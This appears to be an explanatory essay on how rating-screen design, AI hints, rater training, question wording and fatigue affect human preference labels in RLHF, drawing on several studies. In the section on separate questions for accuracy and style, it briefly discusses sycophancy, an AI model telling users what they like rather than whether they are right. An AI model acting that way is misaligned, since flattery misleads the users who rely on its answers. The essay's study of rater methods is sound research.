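Fact-checking tools address the bias toward confident wording more directly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a rating screen that shows reference notes beside the answers, so raters don't have to rely on intuition. In the earlier model of confident wording, accurate notes would help the rater see more of the difference in quality, so a correct but hesitant answer would win more often.

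Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed many errors, which suggests that telling raters to look things up may not be enough. Ready-made notes save raters time searching, but any mistake in the notes will mislead every rater who reads them.

Asking for written reasons is meant to slow down raters who would otherwise pick the longer answer or the one on the left. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters highlight passages they liked or disliked in both answers, explain why, and only then choose. The explanations should be read cautiously because raters may not notice that length influenced them. A rater who writes "more thorough" may have preferred the answer just because it was longer. Highlights are more useful because someone else can check whether the passage that impressed the rater is true.

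### When an AI hint misleads

DxHF's grey shading is an AI model's estimate of what matters, and a rater may adopt it without noticing. The screen for searcher preferences goes further by showing the policy's own analysis of what the user wanted. If that analysis is wrong, the raters grading the policy's answer may misunderstand the question in the same way. Psychologists call this pull toward an initial suggestion anchoring.

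Suppose an unaided rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a hint adds 1.5 to the score of whichever answer the AI favours. The rater then picks the better answer 92% of the time when the hint is right and 38% of the time when it is wrong. If hints are right for 80% of pairs, the result depends on how many votes the developer collects:

| Votes per pair | Majority is right without hints | Majority is right with hints |
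|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 81% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The hint makes single labels more accurate but makes majority votes among many labelers less accurate, because when the hint is wrong, everyone sees the same wrong hint. A reward model has the same problem if the hints are wrong in a consistent direction, for example by treating every caveat as irrelevant.

People react to uninformative cues from an AI, as they did to GPT-4.1's poorly placed hedges in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. As a precaution, a developer could record the rater's choice before showing the hint, then let the rater revise it. The developer could also plant wrong hints in some pairs and count how many raters follow them.

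### Showing, training and asking differently

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether an interface can make people's choices fit the preference model that an algorithm assumes. Participants judged routes in a simulated delivery game, not text. In the game, a van loses a point for most moves, gains a point for each coin, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these rules, then compared short stretches of driving, usually three moves long.

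The researchers tried to steer people toward one of two ways of comparing routes. People could compare only the scores so far, or they could compare the best final scores still possible, which reflect how good the van's decisions were. If one route collects two coins while driving away from the destination, and another heads straight there without collecting any, the coin route has the better score so far (−1 against −3), but the direct route probably has the better possible final score.

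They compared three kinds of intervention with a control group:

- **Extra information.** The screen showed the relevant figures for each route, without telling people to use them. Each group had about 40 people.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate the relevant figure, then practised on pairs with feedback. Each group had 10 people.
- **A new question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

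In a further experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a space game with different rewards.

| Intervention | Target rule | Choices that fit the rule, control group | With the intervention | Rewards learned from the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Extra information | Best possible final score | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
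| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Best possible final score | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Best possible final score | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Best possible final score | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

For the last column, the researchers used the choices to learn a reward for the game, worked out the best way to drive under that reward, and scored the driving by the real rules. "Better" means that, for most dataset sizes, the learned reward led to near-perfect driving more often than the reward learned from the control group's choices.

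Extra information had a large effect, but it isn't a practical remedy, because the developer must already know the true reward to show the right figures. Training worked nearly as well in the original game. However, the trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, such as which path had the highest score so far, so part of the apparent effect of training may come from the wording.

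Rewording the question alone had a smaller effect, and not always the intended one. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each route ended up. The answers instead moved significantly toward a rule that judges the quality of the decisions regardless of luck. A developer who rewrites a question should test the new wording on people before using it.

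Clear instructions did reduce indecision. The control group in the training experiment answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 and 9 in the two trained groups.

Training also roughly doubled the time people needed, so the researchers paid $7.50 per person instead of $3.75. They discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment because those people misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. If everyone was paid, including the people excluded, each usable rater cost about $12 with training and $8 without. The researchers removed nine of 19 people from each of two training groups but only one of 11 from the third, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

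### Fitting the model and being right

These results show that an interface can make people more predictable without improving their judgments. People trained to use the score so far followed that rule about three quarters of the time, but when asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged 4.2 out of 7. Those trained on the best possible final score averaged 6.3. The first group had practised ignoring how well a route was likely to turn out later, which is a poor way to try to win the game.

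Training on the score so far also made the learned rewards worse, although the choices fit the assumed model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of that model. If both routes have three moves, adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change which route scores higher, but it can change the best way to drive. If every move earned a point instead of costing one, the van might score higher by driving around indefinitely than by reaching its destination.

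A reward model could easily fit votes on chatbot answers very well without learning anything about quality. If raters were asked which answer is longer, they would agree almost perfectly, and the model could predict nearly every vote. In the game, the researchers could check the learned reward against known rules, which a developer collecting votes on poems or personal advice doesn't have.

The particular rules that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared also matter less for single chatbot answers, because the difference between the score so far and the final outcome arises in tasks with many steps. They expect their approach to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks. Their more general finding, that wording and training can change people's choices even when everyone has learned the same rewards, still applies to single answers.

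### Breaks and session limits

The two-game experiment also gives some evidence about tired raters. People who had learned to calculate the best possible final score found it harder to focus than those who had learned the simpler rule (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point difficulty scale). They also rated themselves worse at the calculation, and their choices in the new game didn't move toward the rule they had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the mental load wore them out. If so, long instructions can leave raters with less attention for the task.

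Breaks should reduce tiredness but may not correct a drifting standard. The rater in the earlier example, who got worse over 100 pairs, was right about 65% of the time on average. If that rater takes a break after 50 pairs and it undoes all three effects, average accuracy rises to 77%. If the break restores attention but leaves the drifted standard in place, the average is 74%. To recover the rest, the developer could show the instructions and a few worked examples again before the second half.

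A time limit may also be inadequate, because a rater can read many distressing conversations in a short session, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that sustained stress changes which replies raters prefer. If they are right, developers should also limit how many of those conversations each rater sees, or mix them with ordinary ones.

To test the effect of a break, a developer could randomly assign raters to work with or without one and give everyone the same final pairs, including some in which the shorter answer is better.

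### Separate questions for accuracy and style

A single vote combines accuracy, tone, length and everything else the rater noticed. Asking about these qualities separately should stop a pleasant tone from hiding a false claim. On the screen for searcher preferences, for example, raters first score each answer for factual grounding, safety and format, then choose between them.

Earlier experiments suggest that this separation is only partial. In Hosking and colleagues' study, going off topic also lowered an answer's accuracy ratings, and in Kern and colleagues' study, the order of the questions changed people's labels. Giving each question to a different group of raters would avoid some of this influence, but each group would still see the whole answer.

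Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, proposes a more thorough separation, in which each quality has its own raters, instructions and way of combining votes. The right arrangement depends on what the raters are for:

| Role of the raters | Example of a question | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's own standard | "Which best fits company policy?" | People who judge as the developer would |
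| Provide evidence about a fact | Is this dosage correct? | People who know the subject |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample |
| Decide on the public's behalf | Should the system be able to say this? | A representative sample whose decision the developer accepts |

When instructions leave their role unclear, raters mix these judgments together. A rater told only to pick the more "helpful" answer may think of the company's rules, the user's feelings or their own taste. Coyne leaves open whether this confusion partly explains sycophancy. It plausibly could, since raters asked which answer a user would like should often choose differently from raters asked whether the user is right.

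The obvious objection is the extra time and computing power required. At the speeds Yang and colleagues recorded for lawyers, scoring two drafts against a detailed checklist would take about five times as long as comparing them. Coyne acknowledges that separate training pipelines also need more computing power, and that at some point adding another pipeline would not be worth it. Accuracy and style would be sensible criteria to separate first, because the best people to judge a medical claim may have no special insight into tone.

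The developer also has to decide how much each quality counts. Suppose one answer leads by 1 on accuracy and the other leads by 2 on style. The accurate answer wins only if accuracy gets more than two thirds of the weight. Coyne doesn't solve this problem, but points out that a single overall vote involves weights too. With separate questions, the developer can see the weights and change them without collecting new votes.

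### Who steers the answer

Any change to the question gives the developer more influence over the result. Coyne thinks this is legitimate when raters are openly applying the developer's standard. OpenAI's researchers said of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected raters using agreement with their own judgments, with a soft threshold of 75%. A company misleads people if it selects raters for agreeing with it, then presents their votes as independent evidence of what the public wants.

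Raters may answer differently when they are told what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. A developer should know whether it has collected raters' own judgments or what they thought the AI should learn, though neither is obviously wrong to use.

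D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research and should meet similar standards. They find that current practice falls short on four of them:

- **Construct validity**, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to. A question about helpfulness fails this standard if the votes mostly follow length.
- **Population definition**, or whose views the raters represent.
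- **Aggregation**, or how the developer combines votes and treats disagreement.
- **Interpretation**, or what the developer concludes from the result.

D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward. They focus on two stages of RLHF, selecting raters and instructing them. They conclude that developers disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose values a finished system reflects. They also regard RLHF as a form of content moderation, because raters' instructions help determine what a chatbot will and won't say.

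Disclosure on this scale is possible, at least in academic work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published their questions, pay, comprehension test and number of excluded participants, which shows that more than half the participants in the wording experiment were excluded. If a company published the same details about its raters, outsiders could check whether it had removed careless raters or raters who disagreed with the company.
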